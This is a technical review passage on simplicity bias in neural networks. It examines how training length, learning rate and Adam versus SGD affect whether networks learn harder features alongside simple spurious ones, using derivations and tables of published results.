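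### Longer training when the simple feature is always right

A model with a single weight shows how slowly the remaining signal accumulates. Let the score be z·s, where the simple feature s always equals the label, so that z is the margin of every example. Measure training time t as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Gradient descent with small steps then follows

dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z).

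Rearranging gives (1 + e^z) dz = dt. If z starts at zero, integrating gives z + e^z − 1 = t. The e^z term soon dominates, so z is close to log t and the example weight, 1/(1 + e^z), is close to 1/t.

The total signal that has reached the network by time t is the sum of the example weight over time. In this model that sum equals the margin z, because the weight is the rate at which z grows. Doubling it requires doubling log t, or roughly squaring t. The margin reaches 4.6, where the loss is 0.01, at t = 103, and it reaches 9.2 at about t = 9,900. A run that took 500 epochs to bring the loss to 0.01 would therefore need about 48,000 epochs in total to double the signal.

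This calculation assumes a constant learning rate. In the 2020 image experiments, the rate fell to a fifth of its previous value every 30 epochs. Weighted by learning rate, all the training after epoch 30 could therefore add only a quarter as much time as the first 30 epochs. Running those networks beyond 500 epochs on the same schedule would have changed almost nothing.

Hidden layers, which the model also leaves out, further disadvantage the harder feature. In a two-layer network, a feature's strength is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, so it grows in proportion to its current size. Suppose the simple feature has strength S, the harder feature has strength H, and H's proportional growth rate is c times that of S, where c is less than 1. Then H grows like S^c. With c = 1/2, doubling S from 4.6 to 9.2 takes about thirty times the training time and raises H by only 41%. The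 harder feature keeps growing throughout training, but its share of the score shrinks.

Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for unlimited training of a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and the logistic loss. In their setting, the input coordinates are independent within each class. One, the linear coordinate, separates the classes with a single cut, and at least one other separates them with a nonlinear boundary. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear coordinate, however many harder ones there are. The theorem requires a wide gap between the classes on the linear coordinate, which favors that coordinate. It also gives no convergence rate, so it cannot be used to predict what a real network does at any particular epoch.

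Experiments with a fully predictive simple feature are consistent with this, but the evidence is limited. Longer training did not help on the crescents, and Yunis's first-round networks still made no use of the photographs after about 2,000 epochs, four times the limit in the 2020 image experiments. However, Yunis's networks were small and fully connected, and photographs are especially hard for such networks to learn.

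### Longer training when there are exceptions

Conflicting examples stop the signal from fading to nothing. Let p be their share of the training data. A network that uses only the simple feature has the lowest loss when its score has a size of log((1 − p)/p). At that point each example that the simple feature gets right has a weight of p, and each conflicting example has a weight of 1 − p. The average over the data set is

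(1 − p)·p + p·(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p),

compared with 0.5 at the start of training. The ratio between the two is 4p(1 − p). Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive this same ratio as the factor by which an already learned simple feature reduces the harder feature's gradient. With 1% of conflicting examples the ratio is about 0.04, so the harder feature learns 25 times more slowly, but the rate does not keep falling while the network still depends on the simple feature alone. With no conflicting examples the ratio is zero.

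In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow the competition between a shortcut and a harder feature through most of training. Their inputs are strings of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label indicates whether the first two bits differ (XOR), and the third bit is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a share p of examples. Both layers of the network learn, the loss is logistic, and each step uses a new batch, so the network cannot memorize examples. Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that, without a shortcut, such a network can learn XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d.

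LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that this much training is not enough when the shortcut is present and p shrinks faster than 1/log d as the strings get longer. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on those where it is wrong. Early on, both features grow by a similar factor per step, but the shortcut gets an additional push about √d times larger. Once the shortcut dominates the score, two separate effects hinder the learning of XOR. The example weights fade, as in the derivation above, and the hidden units become less sensitive to XOR. Each unit outputs zero until its input passes a switching point, and it learns about XOR mainly from examples close to that point. A large weight on the shortcut moves nearly all examples away from that point, so restoring the example weights would remove only part of the obstacle.

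The proof ends at the training time that XOR alone would need. For a constant p, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze an idealized single unit in which the shortcut has settled at its best score. The harder feature, starting at a small strength w₀, overtakes the shortcut at time

log(√g / w₀) / (2p(1 − p)g), where g = log((1 − p)/p).

For w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives the following times, again measured as learning rate multiplied by steps.

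| Share of conflicting examples | Harder feature's gradient relative to training without the shortcut | Time until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.0040 | 404 |

The time grows without limit as p approaches zero. In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough share of conflicting examples, several hidden units switched to XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept the shortcut, so the network used both.

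Qiu and colleagues observed late learning in a wider range of tasks. In one, the simple feature was the parity of four bits (whether an odd number of them are −1) and the harder feature was the parity of ten. In another, both features were staircase functions, which a network can learn one bit at a time. A network with 100 hidden units trained on a continuous supply of new examples. As the simple feature agreed with the label more often, the time the network needed to learn the harder feature changed little up to about 80% agreement, then rose steeply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the harder feature perfectly.

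Retraining the last layer on balanced data, to measure decodability, consistently improved the use of the harder feature, with the largest gains early in training. The network's representation therefore contained more of that feature than its predictions reflected. The simple feature remained decodable long after the network had learned the harder one, unless the two had agreed in only about 60% of examples.

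Some of these results required a supply of new examples. When Qiu and colleagues limited the parity data to 20,000 or 40,000 examples, many runs ended with the network making little use of the harder feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. A network that sees the same examples repeatedly can memorize the exceptions, as in the linear model of Puli and colleagues, and memorizing them removes the remaining signal as effectively as learning the harder feature would.

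Late learning therefore occurred in these studies only with conflicting examples, and most reliably with unlimited data. In the 2020 experiment with the noisy linear coordinate, an intermediate case, a tenth of the examples were ambiguous and had random labels. For any score, the weights under the two labels add up to 1, so these examples kept an average weight of 0.5 as long as a network used only the linear coordinate. The average over the whole data set therefore could not fall below 0.05, a tenth of its starting value. Yet the networks did not learn the harder coordinates in 10 million steps, even when strong weight decay prevented memorization.

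Fading example weights cannot fully explain that failure. The signal may have come from too few examples, or the linear coordinate may have made the hidden units insensitive to the bands, as the shortcut did with XOR. Strong weight decay may also have kept the weights too small to represent seven bands.

The effect of a stopping rule depends on whether some training examples conflict with the simple feature. If a share p of examples conflicts, a network that uses only the simple feature cannot bring the training loss below −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p). With 1% of examples conflicting, this minimum is 0.056, so a network that trains until the loss is 0.01 must learn the harder feature or memorize the exceptions. The simple feature alone can reach that loss only if fewer than about 0.13% of the examples conflict. A limit on the number of epochs does not ensure that the network learns more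 than the simple feature, and when exceptions are rare, it can end training while the network is still learning the harder feature.

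## Learning rate

The equations for long training assume small steps and measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so in them a larger learning rate only takes a network to the same place in fewer steps. A large step, however, can carry a weight past the value at which the loss is lowest. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) that networks trained with larger learning rates tend to rely less on simple features. Their explanation depends on conflicting examples, which are present in all their data sets with a known simple feature.

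### Results on data with exceptions

Barsbey and colleagues used six artificial data sets. In each, the harder feature always matches the label and the simple feature usually does:

- **Parity:** the label is the parity of a long block of bits, and the simple feature is the parity of a shorter block.
- **Moon-star:** the label is the shape of an object, and the simple feature is the quadrant of the image it appears in.
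- **Colored MNIST:** the label is the digit, and the simple feature is its color.
- **Double MNIST:** the label is a dim digit on the left, and the simple feature is a brighter digit on the right.
- **MNIST-CIFAR:** the label is the object in the photograph, and the simple feature is the handwritten digit. This version has ten classes.
- **Corrupted CIFAR-10:** the label is the object in the photograph, and the simple feature is the type of image corruption.

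Conflicting examples make up 2.5% of the training data in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and 10% in the other four datasets. Fully connected networks did poorly on the two photograph tasks, so Barsbey and colleagues raised the share to 25% for those networks.

The researchers trained most networks using SGD with a constant learning rate, in batches of 100 and without weight decay, until training accuracy reached 100%. They increased the learning rate until training diverged or test accuracy collapsed. The test data were unbiased, meaning the simple feature had no connection to the label, so a network that used only that feature would score about 10% on a task with ten classes.

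The paper's supplement gives the lowest and highest unbiased accuracy in each sweep. In most sweeps, the lowest learning rate was between 0.001 and 0.01 and the highest was between 0.1 and 0.5.

| Data | Fully connected | Convolutional | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.7–76.1% | 88.2–91.5% | 68.3–91.5% | 55.7–86.4% | 61.6–85.3% |
| Double MNIST | 69.3–72.5% | 84.0–94.6% | 85.4–95.6% | 42.0–95.7% | 43.1–96.1% |
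| MNIST-CIFAR | 35.2–35.4% | 24.5–41.7% | 26.2–47.5% | 23.3–34.4% | 24.9–33.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 46.9–51.9% | 43.6–48.5% | 35.2–47.8% | 36.3–45.5% | 37.8–47.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, although the highest rate was not always the best. The largest gain was about 54 points, for ResNet-50 on Double MNIST. Fully connected networks gained little on images, and almost nothing on MNIST-CIFAR, where their learning rates ranged only from 0.001 to 0.01. On the parity task, however, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a small fully connected network improved from 55.3% to 85.7%.

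None of these networks had extreme simplicity bias, even at the worst learning rate. All the image networks in the table scored well above 10%, so the harder feature must have influenced their predictions. The experiments show that the learning rate can change how much a network relies on a simple feature, but they don't show that it can make a network use the harder feature if it currently uses only the simple one.

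Some of the gain on photographs probably comes from better recognition of photographs in general, since large steps also help when nobody has added a simple feature. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and its test error ranged from 35% to 12% depending on the size and schedule of the steps. A network that recognizes photographs better will score higher on MNIST-CIFAR even if it is just as biased toward the digits. Barsbey and colleagues suggest instead that large steps help on ordinary photographs because they reduce reliance on hidden simple features such as backgrounds. They found that networks trained with higher learning rates based their predictions less on background pixels, but nobody knows which simple features those photographs contain or how often they mislead. Double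 MNIST gives clearer evidence because networks learn handwritten digits easily, so poor digit recognition can hardly explain an accuracy of 42%.

The pattern held in several other settings, including training with Adam and cutting the learning rate to a tenth after 1,000 steps. It also held for a pretrained Swin Transformer on the CelebA portraits, but the gain was modest, with worst-group accuracy ranging from 40.9% to 48.2% as the learning rate went from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. Training past 100% accuracy, until the loss fell below 0.00001, made almost no difference at either low or high learning rates. By then the networks had fitted every conflicting example, so those examples provided little further training signal.

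### Comparison with other training settings

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time. Two of these, focal loss and adaptive SAM, change the loss and the optimizer respectively. Focal loss multiplies an example's loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so examples it already classifies well count for less. Adaptive SAM is a version of sharpness-aware minimization that scales the loss-increasing change it makes to each weight by that weight's size. The table gives the highest unbiased accuracy that a ResNet-18 reached in each sweep.

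| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 96.4% | 47.5% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 95.7% | 46.4% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 90.3% | 95.9% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay | 89.7% | 97.1% | 47.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 95.9% | 40.4% |
| Adaptive SAM | 91.0% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
| High learning rate with weight decay | 94.3% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

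The learning rate has no clear advantage in accuracy over weight decay, batch size or momentum. Focal loss and adaptive SAM were less accurate only on MNIST-CIFAR. The paper also supports large learning rates with evidence on compressibility (how much accuracy a network keeps after some of its units are removed) and on how selectively the network's units respond to the true classes.

Changing the batch size or momentum has partly the same effect as changing the learning rate. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' analysis, training with batches of B examples is like dividing the step size by B, so smaller batches act like larger steps. Momentum of β makes each gradient affect later steps too, which multiplies its total effect by 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.01 has roughly the same long-run effect as 0.1 without momentum.

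Later work on batch size is consistent with this. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on a two-class version of Colored MNIST. Smaller batches reduced reliance on color, while random noise in the images increased it. Their theory attributes the benefit of small batches to randomness in the gradients. In their model, training on the whole data set at once favors the shortcut, and training on small batches favors the harder feature. The model assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, so it cannot explain how a network first learns the harder one.

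### How large steps could weaken the simple feature

Barsbey and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which depends on how confident the network becomes:

1. The network learns the simple feature first. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that a network's outputs early in training already separate the examples that carry such a feature.
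2. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, and the outputs grow with them.
3. The network still classifies by the simple feature, so it now makes confident errors on the conflicting examples.
4. These errors dominate the loss of the batch, and the resulting updates reduce the network's use of the simple feature.

For the fourth step, they consider a network that predicts from the simple feature alone, with all its outputs multiplied by k. They prove that as k grows, the loss on a conflicting example grows in proportion to k, while the loss on the other examples shrinks like e^(−αk), where α is their original margin. The ratio of the first loss to the second therefore grows like k·e^(αk).

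To see how this affects the gradient, suppose a batch has 100 examples, 5 of them conflicting, and the score is a weighted sum of two features, each equal to +1 or −1. So far the network uses only the simple feature, and its outputs all have the same size. The gradient's push on a feature is then the total weight of the examples where the feature is right, minus the total weight of those where it is wrong.

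| | Outputs of size 1 | Outputs of size 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each conflicting example | 1.31 | 5.01 |
| Loss of each other example | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| Conflicting examples' share of the batch loss | 18% | 98% |
| Total weight of the 5 conflicting examples | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Total weight of the other 95 examples | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Push on the simple feature | +21.9 | −4.3 |
| Push on the harder feature | +29.2 | +5.6 |

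The batch strengthens the simple feature when the outputs have size 1 and weakens it when they have size 5. The effect reverses at log(95/5), or about 2.9, where the two groups of examples cancel out. Small steps raise the outputs to that level gradually. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove for their idealized single unit that, with vanishingly small steps and no harder feature, the simple feature's strength rises steadily toward this level and never passes it. A large step can take the outputs from 1 to 5, and the next updates then weaken the simple feature.

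The conflicting examples dominate mainly because the other 95 have almost stopped contributing. The total weight of the conflicting examples rises only from 3.7 to 5.0, since no example can have a weight above 1. The harder feature also receives less push than before, but it benefits because it keeps growing while the simple feature shrinks.

Barsbey and colleagues support this account with a second proof, for a network with separate parts for the simple feature, the harder feature and everything else. As the network's outputs grow, the gradient on the part for the simple feature becomes exponentially larger than the gradient on the part for the harder one. But much of this conclusion follows from the proof's assumption that the harder part has already settled on a stable rule and that conflicting examples no longer change it.

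The assumption is based on measurements of a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST. At a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the units that responded more to the digit than to the color after about ten steps still did so at the end of training, while units that responded more to color often switched. In a fully connected network, a unit's use of color built up until a large gradient abruptly reduced it. The researchers presume that conflicting examples caused that gradient but did not test this directly.

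Across learning rates, unbiased accuracy correlated closely with the highest share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples during training. The mechanism predicts this correlation, but the learning rate could also raise both quantities independently. A more direct test would keep the learning rate high and cap the loss of each conflicting example. If the mechanism is right, most of the gain in unbiased accuracy should disappear.

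Weight decay raised accuracy about as much as a large learning rate did, which complicates the account. Weight decay keeps weights small, so it should hold back the growth in outputs that the mechanism requires. But a ResNet rescales its activations after each layer, so shrinking its weights makes each step larger relative to them. Weight decay can therefore also act like a higher learning rate, and its success does not refute the mechanism. It could also help by making exceptions harder to memorize.

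Puli and colleagues had suggested that large steps might also help by keeping a network from reaching the solution with the largest margins, which can favor the shortcut. They reported that the average losses on conflicting and other examples were closer together in networks trained with large steps. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on two data sets. On Double MNIST, the ratio of the average loss on the other examples to that on conflicting ones was 0.0095 at a low learning rate and 0.0000074 at a high one. On Colored MNIST, the two ratios were nearly equal, at 0.0039 and 0.0034.

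The idea that finite steps can make a network drop a misleading feature predates the 2025 paper. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) studied "opposing signals", strong features that push the network in opposite directions on different training examples. A blue background, for instance, might suggest an airplane in some photographs and mislead the network in photographs of birds. As Barsbey and colleagues summarize that work, the loss curves more and more sharply in the directions that represent such a feature, and the network eventually gives the feature less weight. This did not happen when training followed the gradient continuously instead of in discrete steps. Barsbey and colleagues add evidence that the size of the steps matters, and they tie the effect to conflicting examples that the experimenter can count.

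### Large steps and simpler solutions

Earlier work gives reasons to expect the opposite effect, that large learning rates make networks favor simple features. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019), Li, Wei and Ma analyzed a network with one hidden layer, trained on data containing two patterns. In the first pattern, a single linear boundary separates the classes, but the pattern is noisy and takes many examples to learn. In the second, one class lies between two groups of the other, and there is little noise. In their illustration, 60% of the examples contain both patterns, 20% only the first and 20% only the second. Whenever a pattern is present, it matches the correct label.

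They proved that a network with a large initial learning rate first learns only the linear pattern, then learns the banded pattern after the rate drops. The banded pattern requires a precise arrangement of hidden units, which the random noise in large steps keeps disrupting. With a small rate from the start, the network learns the banded pattern quickly, which leaves little error on the examples that contain both patterns. It then has to learn the linear pattern mostly from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern, so it learns it poorly.

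Here, a small learning rate makes the network neglect the linear pattern, which is the feature that needs fewer linear pieces. This reverses the usual simplicity bias because the linear pattern is so noisy. With a large learning rate, the network learns the linear pattern first, as usual.

Andriushchenko and colleagues link large steps to simplicity more directly. With large steps, SGD bounces between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the training loss stays roughly constant for long periods. They show that the randomness of SGD is equivalent to adding random errors to the labels, with a variance proportional to the training loss, so the noise persists while the loss stays high. They conjecture that this noise shrinks whatever the network does not need in order to fit the data.

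Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect by the share of units that are active for a typical input, counting units with nearly identical activity as one. In the last block of a DenseNet trained on photographs, this share was typically 50% to 60% with small steps and 10% to 20% with larger ones. In a smaller experiment, they trained a network with 100 hidden units to fit a curve to 12 points. A longer period of large steps produced a curve with fewer straight segments, which is simpler in almost the same sense that Shah and colleagues use. Test error fell along with the number of active units, but Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether one causes the other on natural images.

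This preference for simpler solutions is compatible with the results of Barsbey and colleagues if it applies to the whole solution rather than to single features. In about 1,500 of Colored MNIST's 60,000 training images, the color conflicts with the digit. A network that relies only on color must also memorize those images, which takes many additional pieces of decision boundary. Digits are harder to recognize than colors, but a single rule based on digits covers every image. Noise that removes unneeded units could make the memorized exceptions hard to maintain, leaving the digit rule as the simpler way to fit all the data.

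No experiment has confirmed this explanation, and one finding counts against sparse activity as the cause. Barsbey and colleagues report that unbiased accuracy starts to rise at lower learning rates than sparsity does. For ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy ranged from 26% to 48%, while their measure of how much a few units dominate the activations ranged only from 0.29 to 0.34. They conclude that sparse activity is a by-product of large steps.

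### When the simple feature is always right

The mechanism of Barsbey and colleagues needs conflicting examples. Suppose instead that all 100 examples in the batch agree with the simple feature. The push on each feature is then 26.9 when outputs have size 1 and 0.7 when they have size 5. No example pushes the simple feature down at any output size, so larger outputs only make the gradient fade sooner.

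The noise that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe fades too, because it shrinks with the training loss. Steps large enough to keep the loss high would sustain the noise. But when the simple feature already fits every example, noise that removes unneeded features would be more likely to remove the harder one, so a large learning rate might strengthen the bias.

In the 2020 grid search with a noisy simple coordinate, which lies between the two cases, no learning rate from 0.001 to 0.3 made the networks use the harder coordinates. The steps were probably large enough, since a rate of 0.3 with the search's highest momentum, 0.95, acts in the long run like a rate of about 6, whereas Barsbey and colleagues went no higher than 0.75 with SGD in their main experiments.

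The type of error more likely explains the different results. An example changes a coordinate's weight in proportion to the example's value on that coordinate, and the ambiguous examples in the 2020 data have values close to zero on the linear coordinate. Misclassifying one therefore does little to reduce the network's use of that coordinate, however large the outputs become, whereas misclassifying a truly conflicting example would reduce it much more.

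Two other differences could matter. The 2020 search used only fully connected networks, which gained least from large learning rates on images. Its harder coordinates also had seven bands, so a single cut barely separates the classes, whereas it can partly separate handwritten digits. Neither seems sufficient by itself, because the parity task of Barsbey and colleagues also used a fully connected network and a harder feature that no single cut can detect, and accuracy still varied by 30 points. But the parity task may have been easier than finding seven bands.

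The 2020 image networks provide an indirect test of whether a large learning rate helps when the digit is always right. They started at a learning rate of 0.05 with momentum of 0.9, roughly equivalent to 0.5 without momentum. The highest rate Barsbey and colleagues used for ResNet-50 on MNIST-CIFAR images was 0.1. If the 2020 networks used batches of 256, their rate was still about twice as high after adjusting for batch size. Yet the 2020 ResNet-50 ignored the photographs completely. This suggests that a large learning rate is not enough to make a network use the photographs when the digit is always right. The comparison is rough, because the 2020 task had two classes instead of ten and training stopped at a loss of 0.01, which may have taken only a few epochs.

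Li, Wei and Ma varied the learning rate on data containing a shortcut that, judging by their description, never conflicts with the label. The shortcut was a patch of 7 × 7 pixels added to CIFAR-10 images. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only the patch, and 64% had both the patch and the photograph. The patches were easy to memorize but not easy to separate with a simple boundary. With a small learning rate, the network learned the patch very quickly. With a large initial rate, it learned the patch only after the rate dropped at epoch 30.

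Using the patch early made the network worse at recognizing photographs. With a small learning rate, it classified 70% of images without a patch correctly, compared with about 83% for a network trained at a small rate on the full set of ordinary photographs. Li, Wei and Ma infer that the first network learned the photographs from only a small fraction of the images. At a small learning rate, adding noise inside the network and reducing it at epoch 30 also delayed learning of the patch. This suggests that large steps helped in this experiment because of their randomness.

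The experiment shows that a large learning rate can change which feature a network learns first even when no example conflicts with the shortcut. It does not test whether the learning rate can prevent complete neglect, because a fifth of the images had no patch and every network therefore had to learn something from the photographs. Li, Wei and Ma also tested images with only a photograph or only a patch, but this does not show which one determines a network's prediction when the two disagree. Training networks at a range of learning rates on the original two-class MNIST-CIFAR images, then applying the randomization test, would answer both questions.

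## Adam compared with stochastic gradient descent

Adam changes how far different weights move relative to each other, whereas a higher learning rate lengthens every weight's step by the same factor. Adam could therefore help a network learn a harder feature whose gradient is weak. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, report that networks trained with Adam rely less on simple features than networks trained with SGD. In the 2020 experiments, networks trained with either optimizer ignored the harder features completely. The training data probably account for much of the difference between these results, because Adam's gain on the MNIST-CIFAR images depended on having enough conflicting examples.

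### How Adam approximates sign descent

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight w, and η the learning rate. SGD updates the weight by

w ← w − η·g.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

With the usual values, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them at step t by using m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

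At the first step, m̂ = g and v̂ = g². If ε is negligible, their ratio is g/|g|, which is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by exactly η. Repeating this rule at every step is called sign descent, because it uses only the sign of each gradient. For two weights with gradient (1, 0.01) and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step is:

| Rule | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
|---|---|---|
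| SGD | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| Adam | −0.1 | −0.1 |

On later steps, how far Adam moves a weight depends on how consistent the gradient is. If the second gradient stays at 0.01, m̂ and √v̂ both stay at 0.01 and the weight keeps moving by 0.1. If it alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, m̂ falls almost to zero while √v̂ stays at 0.01, and the weight hardly moves. A weak gradient therefore moves a weight as far as a strong one only if it keeps its sign.

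Adam also counteracts the fading of example weights, because m̂ and √v̂ shrink together if the fading is slow compared with the 1,000 steps that v covers. In the earlier single-weight model, the margin grows like log t under gradient descent but in proportion to t under sign descent. A harder feature can then keep growing after the network has fitted the training data, although the simple feature keeps growing too.

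Adam rescales the update to each weight rather than each feature, so its effect depends on how the inputs encode the features. Suppose a linear model has one input per feature and the gradient is again (1, 0.01). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees mixes the features, and the gradient becomes about (0.70, 0.71). Sign descent now changes both weights by the same amount, but this step lies entirely along the first feature, so the model's use of the second doesn't change. SGD takes the same step in either coordinate system.

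### A straight boundary and a bent one

Vasudeva and colleagues proved that the two rules can lead to different boundaries on data with two informative coordinates. In one version, the positive examples form two clusters centered at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative examples form one cluster centered at (−0.375, 0). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 along both coordinates. The first coordinate is the simple feature, because a single cut at zero misclassifies only about 0.6% of examples. Along the second, the negative examples lie between the two positive clusters, with some overlap. The best boundary uses both coordinates and bends around the negative cluster.

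The network has one hidden layer, where each unit outputs max(0, w·x) and has an output weight fixed at +1 or −1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the incoming weights of every unit turn toward (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The decision boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, so the classification doesn't depend on the second coordinate.

Under sign descent, the units with a negative output weight also turn toward (−1, 0), but those with a positive output weight turn toward (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on their starting weights. For a point just left of the vertical axis and above the horizontal one, the units along (1, 1), a quarter of all units, contribute (x₁ + x₂)/4. Those along (1, −1) contribute nothing, and the half with a negative output weight contributes x₁/2. The sum is (3x₁ + x₂)/4, so the upper half of the boundary is 3x₁ + x₂ = 0. The lower half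 is its mirror image.

This difference comes from a small imbalance in the gradient. A positive unit that responds slightly more to the upper cluster than to the lower one gets a weak push toward the upper cluster and a stronger push along the first coordinate. The stronger push determines the unit's final direction under gradient flow, whereas sign descent makes both pushes the same size. In the negative units, the second weight overshoots and reverses at every step, so it does not move on average.

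The two theorems assume two input coordinates, equally wide clusters and population gradients, which are averaged over the whole distribution instead of a finite training set. They also use the linear loss, −y·f(x), which gives every example a weight of 1 whatever its margin. Unequal gradient strengths are therefore enough to make gradient flow learn a straight boundary here, even without fading example weights.

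Sign descent is Adam with β₁ = β₂ = 0, so Vasudeva and colleagues also analyzed Adam with both values close to 1. For this analysis they shrank each cluster to a point, which weakens the contrast between Adam and gradient descent. With the cluster centers given above, their formulas imply that about 30% of the hidden units use the second coordinate under Adam, compared with about 15% under gradient descent. The decision boundary bends under both methods, but more under Adam.

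The contrast also appeared with the logistic loss and 5,000 training examples. Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher in one run and about 0.6 points higher when the clusters were closer together. Adam's boundary was less bent when it trained on batches of 50 examples than when it used the full data set at every step. This may be because noise in small batches can reverse the sign of a weak gradient.

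### Experiments on images, bits and text

Only one of the image experiments in *The Rich and the Simple* used a simple feature that fully predicted the label. Vasudeva and colleagues put a red patch of 2 × 2 pixels on images of the digit 0 and a green one on images of 1 and 2. They trained one two-layer network with SGD and another with Adam to tell the two classes apart, stopping when the loss reached 0.005, then switched the patch colors on the test images. Accuracy was 66.6% for SGD and 86% for Adam. A linear classifier trained on the same task agreed with the SGD network on 95.5% of test images and with the Adam network on 84%.

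Neither network showed extreme simplicity bias. A network that used only the patch would get every switched image wrong, but even the SGD network classified two thirds of them correctly. Adam made the network rely more on the digits and less on the patch, but the SGD network already used the digits.

The researchers made the digit match the label in 95% or 99% of their MNIST-CIFAR training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for up to 500 epochs and tested it on equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of digit and photograph. The worst-group accuracies below are averages over five runs.

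| Test | SGD, 95% reliable digit | Adam, 95% reliable digit | SGD, 99% reliable digit | Adam, 99% reliable digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.8% | 14.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Digit half blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% | 60.4% | 71.4% |

With 14.2% accuracy in the worst group, the Adam network still relied heavily on the digit, following it on about six of every seven images. When the digit was 99% reliable, Adam's advantage on the original images almost disappeared. Results were similar for the larger ResNet-34, where SGD scored 0.2% and Adam 9.6% at 95% reliability, and both scored about 0.1% at 99%.

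Retraining the last layer shows a more persistent difference between the optimizers. At both levels of reliability, the photographs were more decodable from the Adam networks than from the SGD networks, by 11 to 14 points for ResNet-18. The experiment has no untrained baseline, but it shows that Adam can leave a network with more usable information about the photographs even when the network's predictions almost always follow the digit.

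The comparison may put SGD at a disadvantage. Vasudeva and colleagues report one initial learning rate for each optimizer, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. The SGD rate is a fiftieth of the one Shah and colleagues used on their images, and the smaller batches of 32 probably make up for only part of the difference. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates reduce reliance on the simple feature when some examples conflict with it. A higher SGD rate might therefore have narrowed the gap between SGD and Adam.

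The Boolean experiment is better controlled because Vasudeva and colleagues searched over learning rates for both optimizers. They used Qiu and colleagues' staircase data, with 10,000 strings of 50 bits. The harder feature was a staircase function of eight bits and always matched the label. The simple feature was a single bit that matched the label 90% of the time. At the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, test accuracy was 89.6% for SGD and 97.9% for Adam.

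When the last layer was retrained to predict the harder feature, the correlation between prediction and feature was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam. For the simple feature, the correlation was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. Both kinds of network learned the simple feature early, but the Adam networks later lost much of the information about it. By the end of training, test accuracy had risen to 99.2% with Adam but remained at 89.5% with SGD.

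The size of Adam's advantage depended on the starting weights. Vasudeva and colleagues tried four ways of setting them, and their main result uses the one that produced the largest gap. With the default method in PyTorch, a widely used software library, SGD reached 95.6% and Adam 97.3%.

They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four benchmarks with known groups. Waterbirds and CelebA are image datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, and negation words such as "not" often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, its variation over four runs and the learning rates tried.

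| Data | SGD | Adam | Rates tried for SGD | Rates tried for Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% | 0.001 | 0.00001, 0.0001 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% | 0.0001 | 0.00001, 0.0001 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% | 0.001 | 0.00001, 0.00002 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% | 0.001 | 0.00001, 0.00002 |

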